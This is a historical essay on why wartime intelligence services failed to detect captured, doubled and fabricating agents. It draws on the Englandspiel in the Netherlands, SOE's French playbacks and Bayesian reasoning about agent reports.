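# Why Spy Handlers Fail to Notice Captured, Doubled and Fabricating Agents

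## What can go wrong with an agent, and what does a distant handler see?

Intelligence services learn much of what they want to know from agents, who live where the services' own staff cannot go. The staff member who recruits and directs an agent is an officer, and the CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* defines a "handler" as the case officer who manages an agent. When an agent reports from far away, by radio or letter, a headquarters desk often directs him and receives his reports, so the word "handler" also covers that desk.

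Handlers have repeatedly trusted agents who were deceiving them. During the Second World War, German, British and Soviet services all used captured enemy radio operators to deceive the headquarters that had sent them. Curveball, an Iraqi informant, invented weapons laboratories that the United States cited in its case for war in 2003. In 2009, CIA officers let a suicide bomber onto their base at Khost in Afghanistan because they believed he was their agent.

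### Captured, doubled or fabricating

An agent can be captured and keep reporting under enemy orders. He can work for the enemy by choice or as part of a deal, perhaps from the first day. Or he can make up his reports without any enemy involvement.

A captured agent who keeps reporting is a controlled agent. The service he is supposed to be spying on directs his actions or has messages sent in his name. The wartime form of this was the radio playback (*Funkspiel* in German), in which the captors keep using an agent's radio and codes to deceive his headquarters. The agent may send the messages himself, or he may be in a cell while someone else imitates him.

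A double agent works with two services and deceives one of them on the instructions of the other. Begoum's *Observations on the Double Agent*, a secret CIA article from the early 1960s that the agency released in 1994, emphasizes that the agent withholds something significant from one service because the other told him to. He also gives one service information about the other, or each about the other. Begoum's definition allows for an agent whom one service manipulates without his knowledge, though Begoum thought such cases extremely rare.

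According to Begoum, almost every double-agent case starts in one of three ways. He wrote for officers who run doubles, so we need to look at each from the side of the deceived service instead.

In the first case, an agent voluntarily contacts the enemy in person or by telephone, letter or radio, admits whom he works for and offers to change sides. His original handler sees no sign that he has lost him. In the second, the enemy detects the agent and offers him employment, backed by an open or implied threat. Begoum doubted that such a man's loyalties really change, and noted that some agents of this kind shift allegiance each time they cross the border. The third is the provocation, in which the enemy sends someone, commonly called a dangle, to volunteer as a spy. He usually has a hidden second line of communication, such as another system of secret writing, through which he talks freely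 to his real masters, who control what he sends on the line his new handler knows about.

Begoum also described a quieter version, the "stake-out". A service works out which citizens a foreign service would most like to recruit, recruits them first and waits for the foreign service to approach them. The foreign handler then believes he found the agent himself, so he does not apply the usual wariness about volunteers.

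A fabricator invents reports for money, status or some other private end. Begoum held that he is not a double agent because he works for himself rather than for a service, and so is not an agent at all. An investigator who looks for a hostile service behind a fabricator will find none, and may clear him for that reason. The Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Interagency Source Registry* (1957), a set of papers in which American agencies planned a shared file of their clandestine sources, also treated fabricators separately. Its draft code for dismissed sources had one number for fabricators and "paper mills" (outfits that turn out spurious reports for sale), another for compromise and a third for ineptitude. If a fabricator might go on selling to others, the agencies planned to "burn" him, which meant denouncing him to other American agencies and to friendly foreign services.

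Checking for all of these failures is called validation. It means establishing whether a source is who he claims to be, has the access he claims and is free of hostile control. Access here means the ability and opportunity to learn the secrets in question, or a place where one could expect to learn them, which is one of the definitions in *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (Reagan, 2014). A captured agent normally passes on identity and access but fails on control.

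### Control runs through the communications

"Control" has two meanings, and the difference between them accounts for some of the trouble. A 1953 working group noted in the Intelligence Advisory Committee papers that American agencies used the word for recruiting, employing, directing and paying a source. Begoum used it for the capacity of a case officer and his service to start, change or stop an agent's behaviour through physical or psychological leverage, or by letting the agent see that they could use it. A headquarters can keep a file on an agent, pay him and assign him tasks, and still have no control in Begoum's sense.

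Begoum argued that control of an agent is a matter of degree. Even a service that is being deceived by a double agent keeps some control, because he has to carry out at least part of what it asks. Complete physical control is rare in peacetime and is normally possible only with an agent captured in war. He thought that a service needs at least partial control of an agent's communications, and that this gives it considerable control over the agent himself.

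The reason is easiest to see with a radio agent in a denied area, a territory so closely policed that handlers can hardly meet their agents there. Headquarters deals with him entirely by message, so if he is captured, his captors can read its questions and learn what it does not know. They also control his replies, so they decide whether he seems brave, careless, short of money or well connected. If headquarters sends a courier or a new agent to a place named in those replies, the captors have chosen the place. They can use his radio in this way even if he stays loyal.

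His one way to warn headquarters is a duress signal, an agreed sign that he is acting under force. A common form is the security check, a prearranged feature of each message, such as a deliberate error, whose absence should alert headquarters. Begoum recorded that a number of captured Soviet, British and German agents sent such signals during the war, some while appearing to cooperate fully. That does not mean headquarters acted on them.

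A service may also keep running an agent it knows is under enemy control. Begoum wrote that American officers often did this after an arrest in a denied area, because continued messages might keep the agent alive. Such messages therefore do not prove that headquarters was fooled.

### What reaches the desk

A distant handler must judge an agent by his messages, their timing and style, his bills, and whatever results the handler can observe on the ground. The handler can't see the room the agent is in, the people standing behind him or the look on his face. One well-documented wartime case shows how little that evidence can reveal about the agent's situation.

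Cowden's *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* reconstructs the case of Juan Frutos from the files of X-2, the counterintelligence branch of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency. Frutos, a Spaniard living in Cherbourg, had spied for the Abwehr, German military intelligence, since 1935. In May 1944 the Abwehr gave him two radio sets so that he could report on an Allied landing. He sent ten messages in the two weeks after D-Day, then decided that transmitting had become too dangerous and hid the sets in an attic. The Americans arrested him on 8 July. He quickly confessed and agreed to work for them, and on 25 July he was transmitting again.

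The Germans saw five weeks of silence from a port that the Allies had just taken, and an agent in hiding would have been as silent as one under arrest. X-2's officers worried that a longer gap would look suspicious, which was partly why they kept Frutos in Cherbourg although London wanted him sent to England for more questioning.

Frutos's writing style revealed little more. He had always written tersely and sent one message at a time, so his captors made his reports longer and more detailed only slowly. Begoum later made the same caution a rule for running doubles, telling officers not to teach an agent the skills he needs for the other side's work, since an "inexplicable" improvement would draw suspicion.

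X-2 struggled with the content of the messages. A controlled agent needs feed material, which is true or harmless information released through him to make him credible. X-2 called it "foodstuff", and a committee had to approve every item. The committee was slow and refused anything that might endanger operations, so Frutos could not describe troop movements through Cherbourg harbour that any resident could see. He blamed his limited mobility, his subsources and local security for the gaps, and through October his messages grew so evasive that his case officers were alarmed. The Abwehr responded with praise and more detailed questionnaires.

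Under interrogation after the war, German intelligence officers described the information from their agents in France as low in quality. Abwehr officers had graded the reports without asking who was sending them, and according to Cowden, they had not suspected that the Allies had doubled the agents.

Results on the ground should help more, because there the handler can compare a report with collateral, information from an independent origin, but it can be hard to tell whether the origin is independent. X-2 cited a fictional ship's officer as one of Frutos's subsources and used him to pass false data about convoys and anti-torpedo nets. Allied staffs had edited the data to fit what the Germans already knew and what other accepted agents were telling them. In southern France, one controlled agent exaggerated Allied troop arrivals, and a second, badly placed to report on troops, supported him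 simply by not contradicting him. A desk in Germany would have counted two agents, although one service controlled both.

Handlers could overlook even a plain mismatch between an agent's report and events. In December 1944 two controlled agents reported that Patton's Third Army was moving to the Ardennes in segments, when it was moving all at once. German troops had already met that army by 10 February 1945, when one of the two agents, Henri Giallard, received the Iron Cross.

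Expenses are one of the few things that can bring someone from the handler's side to meet the agent in person. The Allies ran Cesare D'Onofrio, a German agent in Rome, for three months and closed the case after the arrest of a courier who had come to bring him money. More often the handler sees a request and a payment and doesn't know where the money goes. Begoum advised officers running a double agent to make him report whatever the other side gave him and, where possible, hand it over.

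### The odds that an agent is under control

How much should a handler's opinion move when a good report comes in? There is a standard rule for this, Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds. A 10% chance of control is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

*odds of control after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence from a controlled agent ÷ chance of this evidence from a genuine one)*

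Evidence counts against an agent if a controlled agent would be more likely than a genuine one to produce it, and in his favour if less likely. A missing security check, for instance, is strong evidence of enemy control only if free agents seldom forget to include it.

In an invented example, a handler puts the chance that an agent is under enemy control at 10% before any reports arrive. A genuine agent's report is good 90% of the time and a controlled agent's 80% of the time, because the enemy usually finds something worth sending. One good report multiplies the odds of control by 80/90, or about 0.89, so the chance of control falls only from 10% to about 9%, even though the report may have felt like a triumph. Ten good reports, treated as independent, multiply the odds by 0.89 ten times and bring the chance down to about 3%.

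The handler now feels safe, but the calculation treated the reports as independent, and ten reports from a controlled agent all come out of one office. Suppose the 80% is instead the chance that the enemy has decided to build this agent up, and that once it has decided, every report is good. A genuine agent still sends a bad report one time in ten. The first good report lowers the chance of control to 9% as before, but each later one raises it, because the enemy's office is now more likely than a genuine agent to keep up an unbroken run. After ten good reports the chance of control is about 20%. Both versions have the same rate of good reports but make different assumptions about how the enemy works, and the handler cannot tell from the messages which assumption is right.

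If the enemy supplies good reports exactly as often as a genuine agent would, the ratio is 1 and no number of good reports is evidence that an agent is genuine. How close a real enemy comes to this depends on what it is willing to give away. The committee that supplied Frutos released so little material that its agent fell well below the standard of a good genuine one. Begoum thought the Soviets, by contrast, were ready to sacrifice valuable information through an important double. In his view, even a walk-in who reveals something his service would surely never give away may be either honest or a provocation. The man's manner sometimes suggests which, but a handler who is in contact only by radio cannot observe it.

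A poor report should change a handler's estimate more than a good one. With the same invented figures, a controlled agent sends a poor report 20% of the time and a genuine one 10%, so a single poor report doubles the odds of control and raises its probability from 10% to about 18%. It takes six good reports to reverse that increase. But a handler can easily explain poor reports by deciding that the agent is genuine but not very able. A mediocre honest agent sends poor reports too, so the ratio between the two rates moves back towards 1 and suspicion never builds. The Abwehr's low opinion of its men in France would have had this effect, whether or not anyone there reasoned it out.

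The starting probability that an agent is controlled matters as much as the ratio, and handlers are poorly placed to estimate it. According to X-2's own history, no more than two or three German radio agents in its area spied for any length of time without falling under Allied control. Cowden counts Frutos and fifteen others under American control in France and Germany by the spring of 1945, besides those the French ran. On those numbers, an Abwehr officer who picked one of his surviving operators at random should have put the chance that the operator was controlled above 80%. Ten good reports, at the ratio in the first example, would have lowered it to about 62%.

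A handler needs to estimate the chance of fabrication separately from the chance of enemy control. A report that is unlikely to come from a hostile service may be quite likely to come from someone who needs money and is inventing intelligence from newspaper stories. Ruling out enemy control therefore doesn't show that the source has real information.

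## Why did London ignore the warnings from its captured radio operators in the Netherlands?

From March 1942 to April 1944, German counterintelligence ran a radio playback against Britain from the occupied Netherlands. The Dutch call it the Englandspiel, or "England game". It deceived the headquarters of the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which Britain had set up in July 1940 to organise sabotage and resistance in occupied countries. SOE's Dutch section trained Dutch volunteers, dropped them by parachute and directed them by radio. From the summer of 1942 until May 1943, almost every agent it dropped landed among Germans or their Dutch helpers.

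London had plenty of warnings. Captured operators left out their security checks, as SOE had told them to, and people in London noticed.

### The first captured radio

SOE dropped the saboteur Thijs Taconis and his radio operator, Huub Lauwers, on the night of 6 November 1941. *England game*, an account on the Second World War history site TracesOfWar, says the mission was badly prepared. The two men wore identical clothes and carried silver coins that were no longer valid, and a faulty switch in the radio kept Lauwers off the air until January.

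By then an Abwehr informer named Ridderhof had found the two agents. Taconis was recruiting saboteurs through a reserve captain in the resistance, who confided in Ridderhof. Van Rietschoten (2011), drawing on Loe de Jong's official Dutch history of the war, recounts in *De kettingreactie in het Englandspiel* that Ridderhof reported the agents in December to Hermann Giskes, the head of Abwehr counter-espionage in the Netherlands. Giskes told him to go to the North Pole with his story, which gave the operation its German name, Nordpol. Giskes soon changed his mind and gave Ridderhof feed material to win the captain's trust. When SOE dropped weapons for Taconis a few days before the arrests, Ridderhof was in the party that received them.

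The Germans also knew SOE's code system, because SOE had taken it over from the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also called MI6) and a captured SIS operator had explained it to them. On 6 March 1942 they arrested Lauwers, who was carrying three coded messages, in The Hague. They caught Taconis three days later.

Giskes asked Lauwers to keep transmitting, and Lauwers agreed after Giskes promised to spare Taconis a trial and execution. SOE's instructions allowed a prisoner to surrender his code and even to transmit for the enemy, as long as he withheld his security check. Lauwers first sent the three messages he had coded while free, which included the check. About 19 March he sent the first message his captors had composed, and left the check out.

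### Two checks and the word "caught"

*Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024) reproduces an account of the security checks that the British Foreign Office wrote for a Dutch inquiry in 1949. Each agent had a "bluff" check and a "true" one. A captor who knew that checks existed would demand one, so the agent could reveal the bluff check under interrogation, and it would then appear in every message. He was never to reveal the true check, so it should be missing from messages sent after his arrest.

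Lauwers's true security check was a deliberate mistake at the sixteenth letter of a message, or at a multiple of sixteen. He told the Germans that his check was to write "stip" or "step" for "stop", and he used this false check for about seven months.

SIS still handled SOE's radio traffic that spring, since Gregory's *Communicating with the European Resistance* dates the separation of the two networks to 1 June 1942. According to TracesOfWar, SIS noticed that the security check was missing and told SOE. Major Charles Blizard, who headed the Dutch section, blamed poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. De Jong, in van Rietschoten's summary, adds that SOE thought the intelligence in the messages could not have come from the Germans, and believed that the recent weapons drop had gone well. SOE therefore trusted the content of the messages over the missing check, although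 a captor could also supply good content.

On the night of 27 March Arnoldus Baatsen parachuted into the province of Overijssel. Ridderhof met him with the correct password and led him to two Dutch policemen who worked for the Germans. *Dutch agents 1940*, a register of Allied agents sent to the Netherlands, records that Baatsen was arrested on landing (Kluiters, 2008). His interrogators told him that someone in England had betrayed him, and in his shock he talked freely. They used what he told them to convince the next prisoner that they already knew everything.

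Lauwers refused to send any more when he learned of Baatsen's capture, and resumed after Giskes promised again that the prisoners would live. He also continued because he supposed that London had understood his warnings and was now deceiving the Germans. SOE had postponed the agent's arrival, and the supplies it dropped were poor and lacked a transmitter. He could not tell whether he was right, because a headquarters that wanted to exploit a playback would answer as normally as one that had noticed nothing.

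He later said he had also sent more direct warnings. A German operator listened as he sent, so he hid them in the parts of a transmission that carried no text. He sent "cau" in place of QRU, the signal that an operator had no more messages, and "ght" in place of the signal for a change of frequency. Several times he sent the whole word "caught", broken across the five-letter groups of the code, and then signalled that he had made a mistake. He said he also put part of a sentence about working with "Jerry", British slang for Germans, in the meaningless letters that padded the start and end of each message.

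De Jong thought it quite possible for London to miss all of this. The young operators who took down the signals wrote the letters in groups and passed them to others for decoding. The decoders were looking for the text, and "cau" and "ght" stood far apart. A group that the sender had marked as a mistake could be crossed out. The final transcript left out the padding, so the Dutch section never saw it. SOE's telegrams were burned after the war, so the story of "caught" depends on Lauwers's own account. The evidence for the missing checks is better, because a later head of the Dutch section, Richard Dobson, said in August 1945 that telegrams had arrived without them.

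### How much a missing check should have counted

The Foreign Office gave three reasons why nobody drew the right conclusion from the missing security checks in 1942. Interference garbled many messages from the Netherlands, so staff often couldn't tell whether a check was there. Many agents forgot their instructions, and SOE had learned in other countries that a missing check proved little. Lauwers contradicted part of this in 1949, when he testified that his instructors had put great stress on the checks. But if free operators did often forget them, Blizard had some excuse.

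An invented example shows how strongly a missing security check suggests capture. Suppose that genuine operators omit the check in 20% of messages and captured ones in 90%, and that the handler initially puts the chance of enemy control at 10%. One omission multiplies the odds of control by 90/20, or 4.5, raising them from 1 to 9 to 1 to 2, or a 33% probability. Three independent omissions multiply the original odds by about 91, raising the probability to 91%. After one omission the operator is probably still free, but a one-in-three chance of capture is too high to justify parachuting an agent to people the operator has chosen. After three, the handler should assume that the enemy controls the radio.

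But carelessness is a habit, so one operator's omissions are not independent of each other. Suppose the 20% figure arises because one genuine operator in five never uses his security check while the other four always do, and suppose that nine captured operators in ten withhold theirs every time. The first omission raises the probability of capture to 33%, as before. Even after a year of messages without checks, the probability is still 33%, because a careless operator would have left them all out too. A weak transmitter that garbles every message has a similar effect.

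London could have judged a missing security check against the operator's earlier messages. Lauwers had sent 17 messages before his capture, and TracesOfWar reports that the check was correct in all of them. An operator who forgets the check one time in five would get 17 in a row right only about 2% of the time, so Lauwers almost certainly forgot less often than that. If we assume he forgot one time in twenty, a single omission multiplies the odds that he had been captured by 18, which raises the probability from 10% to 67%. A second omission raises it to 97%. SOE's staff did not make this comparison. They looked into each missing check separately and never reviewed an operator's messages over a longer period.

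They could also have considered the different operators' omissions together. One man's forgetfulness does not explain another's, unless SOE had trained them all badly. In May 1949 the Foreign Office conceded, in a private letter that Becker and Becker quote, that several technical signs had meant little individually but should have been enough in combination.

SIS worked with the same kind of volunteers and through the same interference, but it took the checks seriously. It broke off contact when its captured operator Van der Reyden transmitted for the Germans without his check. SOE had no other test that could have shown whether an operator had been captured. It began recording each operator's "fist", his personal way of tapping the Morse key, only in 1943. Even an earlier recording would not have exposed Lauwers's capture before October 1942, because until then he was still sending his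 own messages.

### London's reminder

In May 1942 the Germans caught a second SOE operator, Han Jordaan, who gave them his code but withheld his security check. Giskes and Joseph Schreieder, his partner in the German security police, told London that Jordaan had recruited a new operator, and a German began transmitting as this recruit. The German's first message had no check. London told Jordaan to teach the new man to use one and, according to TracesOfWar, also reminded Jordaan to use his own.

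Lashmar and Staerck (1998), in *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents*, a newspaper report on newly released SOE files, quote one such message as "You ought to use your security checks". They write that it alerted the Germans to the existence of the checks, but Giskes already knew of them, which is why Lauwers had needed a false one to offer him. Giskes learned from the reply that London had looked for Jordaan's check, found it missing and taken the omission for a lapse in training. He could now press Jordaan for the real check, and Jordaan gave it up under that pressure. In July, when another captured operator, Gerard van Hemert, kept his check back, London marked its absence on his telegrams and continued the contact.

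### From one radio to eighteen

SOE helped the Germans find one group after another by telling its agents to contact one another. In late April 1942 it ordered Taconis, who had been in prison for seven weeks, to call at a tobacconist's in Haarlem. One of the Dutch policemen went instead, posing as a member of the resistance. The visit led the Germans to two agents, one of whom revealed a planned meeting in Utrecht. A telephone number in a prisoner's notebook led them to Jordaan.

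British pilots had trouble finding the dropping zones in the dark, so SOE arranged by radio for reception committees to mark them with lights. Giskes controlled the radios, so after that the Germans were waiting when agents landed. Each captured team could bring them another transmitter and code. For one channel, SOE ordered two agents, both already prisoners, to recruit a local operator. It dropped a radio for him, and a German policeman operated it. In June George Jambroes arrived to lead the Plan for Holland, a scheme for a secret army that would rise when the Allies invaded. The Germans found his detailed instructions, which were not in code.

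Lashmar and Staerck write that the Germans controlled 18 radio channels by April 1943. De Jong also counts 18, but in his sequence the seventeenth began with a team dropped in March and the eighteenth with an operator who landed on the night of 21 May. That May, an SOE memorandum described the Dutch sabotage organisation as complete, with 62 cells and some 420 men.

Giskes could easily invent an organisation on paper, but sabotage orders were harder to fake because London might hear whether an explosion had taken place. In August 1942 SOE told the Taconis group to attack a naval radio station at Kootwijk. The Germans fired blanks there for a few minutes, radioed London that the attackers had run into a minefield, and placed a story about a failed attack in the Dutch newspapers. London could read the story but had no way of knowing that the Germans were behind both it and the radio message,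 and it awarded Taconis a decoration.

Orders to come home were even harder for the Germans to handle. London wanted Jambroes to return and report in person, so Giskes announced that Jambroes had died in a gunfight in November 1942. SOE replaced him with Karel Beukema toe Water, whom the Germans had held since September. The following summer, the Germans reported Beukema toe Water dead as well.

Counts of the victims depend on whom the historian includes. Becker and Becker refer to 51 Dutch agents whom SOE dropped and the Germans captured. Lashmar and Staerck found in the files that SOE had sent 56 agents up to October 1943, that the Germans had been waiting for 43 of them, and that only eight of the 56 survived. TracesOfWar also gives a figure of 56, but for the agents in the prison at Haaren in August 1943, eight of whom belonged to SIS. Van Rietschoten compares a research list of 73 names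 with another of 61, and attributes part of the difference to different definitions of an Englandspiel agent.

Most of the dead were murdered at the Mauthausen concentration camp in Austria in early September 1944. Lashmar and Staerck count 36 executions there, while a plaque at the camp commemorates 40 Dutch agents. The higher figure probably includes SIS men, since Kluiters records that at least one, Aart Alblas, died there. De Jong estimated that the whole affair killed about 130 people, including members of the resistance.

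### The messages that were too good

Leo Marks, SOE's young chief of codes, later wrote that he had worked out that the Dutch agents were captured because they never sent an undecipherable message. Agents coded their messages in a hurry and in fear, knowing that direction-finding cars might be closing in, and they made mistakes. Rouse (1998), reviewing Marks's memoir *Between Silk and Cyanide*, reports that early in 1943 about 20% of the messages reaching SOE were undecipherable as they stood. This was true of every country except the Netherlands. Engineering News' *Operation North Pole II* (2018) explains that sending a message again increased an agent's risk of detection, so Marks had an office of women to work out what had gone wrong in such messages.

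A long run of messages without coding mistakes is strong evidence that an agent has been captured. If a fifth of free agents' messages contain mistakes, and each message is independent of the others, the chance of twenty clean ones in a row is about 1%. A prisoner at a table has time to code correctly, and by early 1943 Germans were doing much of the sending. Under Begoum's later rule that a double agent should not improve inexplicably, Giskes should have put some mistakes in.

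Marks's superiors wanted proof, because the Dutch section insisted it had its own ways of checking on its agents. So he sent a message to the Netherlands that only a trained codebreaker could read. A free agent would normally have asked for a repeat, and no such request came. *Leo Marks head of SOE Codes and Cyphers* quotes him as saying that this put the capture of the Dutch agents "beyond doubt". That overstates what one test could show, since a free operator might have missed the message or given up on it. Still, silence was much more likely from captors with a code expert than from a free agent without that training.

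Nearly all of this comes from Marks himself, in a book published more than fifty years later, and too few of SOE's papers survive to check it. The Independent's *Blunders behind enemy lines*, another review of the memoir, says Marks fought for two years to convince his superiors. Rouse has him noticing the pattern early in 1943, which would leave little more than a year before the Germans ended the game themselves. However, SOE's own post-mortem confirms that the head of the section ignored serious doubts raised as early as July 1942. Lashmar and Staerck quote its criticism of a "failure when suspicion had once been aroused to test suspicions".

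### Two escaped prisoners

Colonel Mattheus de Bruyne, the Dutch officer who worked with SOE on the Plan for Holland, did apply a test. From the end of May 1943, he refused to provide more agents until he had met Beukema toe Water in person. The Germans could not meet that demand with messages, and could only report that Beukema was dead.

In June a warning came out of Haaren. Pieter Dourlein, an agent captured in March, had learned Morse in the navy and tapped a message along the heating pipes to a prisoner on the floor below. A chain of helpers passed on word that the Germans had arrested eight parachutists, and it reached London on 23 June. SOE investigated, but according to Becker and Becker the inquiry mostly cast doubt on the source. Supply drops went on, although the RAF was losing more than 10% of its aircraft on these flights, compared with a normal rate of 1 to 3%. By TracesOfWar's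 count, it lost 12 aircraft and 83 men in all.

Dourlein and another prisoner, Ben Ubbink, escaped on the night of 29 August 1943. Giskes at once told London, over one of his channels, that the Gestapo had captured two agents, turned them and sent them to England as spies. The two men reached Bern, Switzerland, in November and reported that the Germans controlled the entire organisation. De Bruyne believed them, but his British colleague did not. They arrived in London on 1 February 1944, where interrogators found contradictions in Ubbink's story. The British held both men in Brixton prison from May until mid-June.

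The suspicion had some basis. Giskes had sent an unwitting courier to England that August, and a staged escape is a good way to plant an agent. But the Germans would have had reason to send an agent with this story only if SOE's network was genuine and they wanted London to abandon it. Giskes's message had also come over a radio that the two men said he controlled, so it could not count as independent evidence against them.

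British services did investigate after the telegram from Bern, and established that something was badly wrong. London's messages contained less and less information, and in February 1944 the Germans found papers on a captured agent showing that London knew. On 1 April Giskes sent an uncoded farewell to the heads of the Dutch section, thanking them for their "long and successful co-operation" and promising any future visitors the same reception.

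### Blunder or betrayal?

Many people in the Netherlands could not believe that anyone had been so careless. In 1949 a Dutch lawyer accused the British of sacrificing the agents for a military or political purpose, and a Dutchman who had worked with SOE blamed a traitor, whom he later named as Seymour Bingham, Blizard's successor. Dourlein and Ubbink had suspected Bingham too. The rumour started with Schreieder, who had told prisoners that a man named Bingham had betrayed them. After the war he said he had done this to break them.

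A Dutch parliamentary inquiry under Leendert Donker published its findings on the secret services in July 1950, after hearing more than 200 Dutch witnesses. It blamed serious errors in London by both the Dutch and British services, and found no treason. It also concluded that the Germans had learned nothing about the Allied invasion from the affair. The Foreign Office preferred to call the failures errors of judgement. The Spectator (1953) nevertheless wrote that the inquiry had left some suspicion of treachery at SOE headquarters.

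Donker's evidence from the British side was thin. The Foreign Office chose which officers he met, sat in on the conversations and told the officers they could withhold whatever they liked. It also gave him the impression that SOE was not responsible for the imprisonment of Dourlein and Ubbink, although SOE had played a decisive part. Becker and Becker doubt that he came away with a better understanding of what had gone wrong.

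Jo Wolters revived the accusation in a 2003 doctoral thesis. He argued that SIS and the Twenty Committee, the body that supervised Britain's own double agents, knew of Lauwers's arrest and exploited it. They let SOE keep dropping agents to mislead the Germans about Allied strategy and hold German troops in the west. The Dutch section's blunders cannot refute this theory, because Wolters supposes that the plotters hid the plan from the section. The theory needs evidence that somebody above the section knew and chose to continue, and Becker and Becker object that the theory rests on no established fact.

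The circumstances also count against a deliberate plan. TracesOfWar notes that the Allies had not chosen an invasion site in 1942, and that nothing suggests the Germans enlarged their garrison because of the Englandspiel. SIS also lost some of its own agents in the arrests that followed from Lauwers's radio, which is hard to reconcile with SIS having directed the plan. De Jong blamed the disaster on incompetence and a poor security system. Ivo Mallet, a Foreign Office official who reviewed the possible explanations in 1949, was writing privately and could be frank about SOE. He found stupidity, laziness or carelessness the least unlikely explanation.

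## Why did the same deception work in France?

While Giskes was running his Dutch radios, another German service began doing the same to F Section, the SOE section for France that worked independently of General de Gaulle. Its head, Maurice Buckmaster, had his own staff, and SOE's secrecy rules should have kept them from hearing of the doubts about the Netherlands. Between the summer of 1943 and the following spring, the Sicherheitsdienst (SD), the Nazi party's security service, played back four F Section radios from Paris. *SOE in France*, the British official history (Foot, 1966), describes drops to three of the resulting false networks. Over about four weeks in February and March 1944, London parachuted 17 agents to fields where the Germans were waiting.

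### A circuit whose members knew one another

The trouble started with a circuit, SOE's term for a network, around Paris. Its organiser was Francis Suttill, whose field name, Prosper, also became the circuit's name. Spartacus Educational's *Prosper Network* dates his arrival to 1 October 1942. His courier, Andrée Borrel, arrived before him, and two radio operators, Gilbert Norman and Jack Agazarian, followed before the end of the year. By June 1943 the circuit and its offshoots operated in about a dozen French departments.

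The circuit's leaders dined together and shared radio channels. Organisers of other circuits came to Paris to see Suttill, and he had been due to meet three of them, from Bordeaux, Lille and elsewhere, in the two days after his arrest. Noor Inayat Khan, an operator who arrived in mid-June to work for an offshoot of the circuit, had lessons from Norman in transmitting.

Gerson ran an SOE escape line from Paris to Spain. His couriers did not know where their travellers came from or were going, and he changed his safe houses every three months whether or not anything had gone wrong. When the Germans arrested ten of his helpers in January 1944, they learned nothing useful and the line kept running. Foot admits that a circuit which had to fight could not have separated its members so completely, but thinks that even a quarter of Gerson's precautions would have saved many of Suttill's people.

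In June 1943 the Germans caught two Canadians, Frank Pickersgill and John Macalister, a few days after they parachuted in. They also got Macalister's radio and codes. On the night of 23 June they arrested Norman and Borrel, and the next morning they were waiting for Suttill in his hotel room. He had moved there recently, and only Norman and Borrel should have known the address. Either one of those two had written it down or the Germans had followed Suttill.

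The Germans arrested hundreds more people because someone told them where the circuit kept its weapons. On 19 July Norman arrived with three Germans at the home of Borrel's brother-in-law and asked for a radio. The family assumed he had bribed the Germans. Josef Kieffer, who ran the case for the SD, swore in 1947 that Suttill had refused to talk and that Norman had made "a very full statement". His interpreter, Ernest Vogt, said that Suttill himself had agreed to give up the weapons if the Germans spared the people guarding them, and had left Norman to explain the bargain to other prisoners. Foot found no direct evidence that Suttill agreed. The Germans killed both men, so the evidence comes largely from their captors and from prisoners who met Norman. Foot calls 400 arrests a conservative estimate, while others put the number as high as 1,500.

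### London's reply to Norman

Norman's radio went silent after his arrest and came back on the air on 29 June. Joseph Goetz, the SD's radio expert in Paris, usually had one of his signallers imitate Norman's touch on the key. The British receiving station reported that the first message was "unusual, hesitant", and could easily have been sent by a flustered man transmitting under protest. By then, several people had told London that the Germans were holding Norman.

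One of the early messages contained Norman's bluff security check but not his true one. London replied that he had left out the true check and should be more careful next time.

Nobody can now verify the exact words, because the original messages have vanished and Foot only paraphrases the reply. Maurice Southgate, an F Section organiser who survived Buchenwald, reported in 1945 that London had sent such replies to several captured men. He quoted one as "My dear fellow, you only left us a week ago", followed by a complaint about the missing check. But he was repeating what other prisoners had told him, and that version can't be Norman's, since Norman had been in France for seven months. Buckmaster dismissed Southgate's report as the work of "an extremely tired man".

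Goetz said the reply finally pushed Norman into practical cooperation. This is plausible, given what the Germans were telling their prisoners. They knew a great deal about SOE's training schools and headquarters, probably from agents caught in the Netherlands, and hinted that they had a man in SOE's Baker Street offices. In April they had also found a photograph of a captured organiser in British uniform among his radio operator's belongings, although London was supposed to search agents before they left. Norman had already heard all this when London told his captors that they were missing a check.

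F Section's staff knew Norman, and thought he was not the sort of man to transmit under duress. France Antelme, an organiser who had just escaped from Paris, agreed at first, saying Norman would have shot himself instead. Buckmaster pencilled "agree" beside the remark.

The section also tried to check the suspect radio by using the radio itself. Nicolas Bodington, one of Buckmaster's senior officers, had gone to Paris with Agazarian in late July to find out what had happened. London sent a message to Norman's radio requesting an address where the two men could make contact, and passed the reply on to them. Neither man thought the address was likely to be safe. They tossed a coin to decide who should go, and Agazarian lost. The Germans arrested him there on 30 July. He told them nothing under torture, and they shot him six weeks before the end of the war.

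### How F Section caught the playback

By 7 August Antelme had read the messages from Norman's radio and changed his mind. They avoided important questions, such as where Prosper was, and dwelt on trivial ones. They did not mention Armel Guerne, a close friend whom Norman had met almost every day, or the flights that carried agents in and out of France.

Antelme could not tell from Norman's character who was sending the messages, but he knew what Norman would have had to mention if he were free, and Goetz did not. Goetz had Norman's codes, and German direction-finding vans had recorded many earlier transmissions, but the SD lacked the time and staff to decipher them. F Section detected the playback about six weeks after the arrest because it had someone in London who knew Norman's daily life in Paris better than the Germans did.

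London had been quicker that spring, when Goetz tried to play back the radio of Marcus Bloom, an operator captured near Toulouse. Bloom gave him no help, and Goetz had no experience of such work. London realised at once that something was wrong, although its officers long disputed what it was, and the traffic ended after a month.

### Noor Inayat Khan's radio

After the summer's arrests, Noor Inayat Khan was F Section's only operator still free near Paris. She refused to fly home until London assured her someone would replace her. In October an informer sold her address, and the Germans arrested her at her flat. In her bedside drawer they found a school exercise book in which she had copied out every message she had sent or received, in cipher and in plain text. Her orders had told her to be "extremely careful with the filing of your messages", and Foot suggests she took this as an instruction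 to keep them.

She told the Germans nothing useful, but they could now study her wording and infer her security checks. They had also listened to her transmitting for months. Even so, their imitation of her did not convince London at first. For two months F Section wrote to her assuming she was probably a prisoner, and around Christmas it asked her questions about her family that it thought only she could answer. The right answers came back after some delay. Foot supposes that she had chatted about her family to Vogt or another prisoner, without thinking it mattered.

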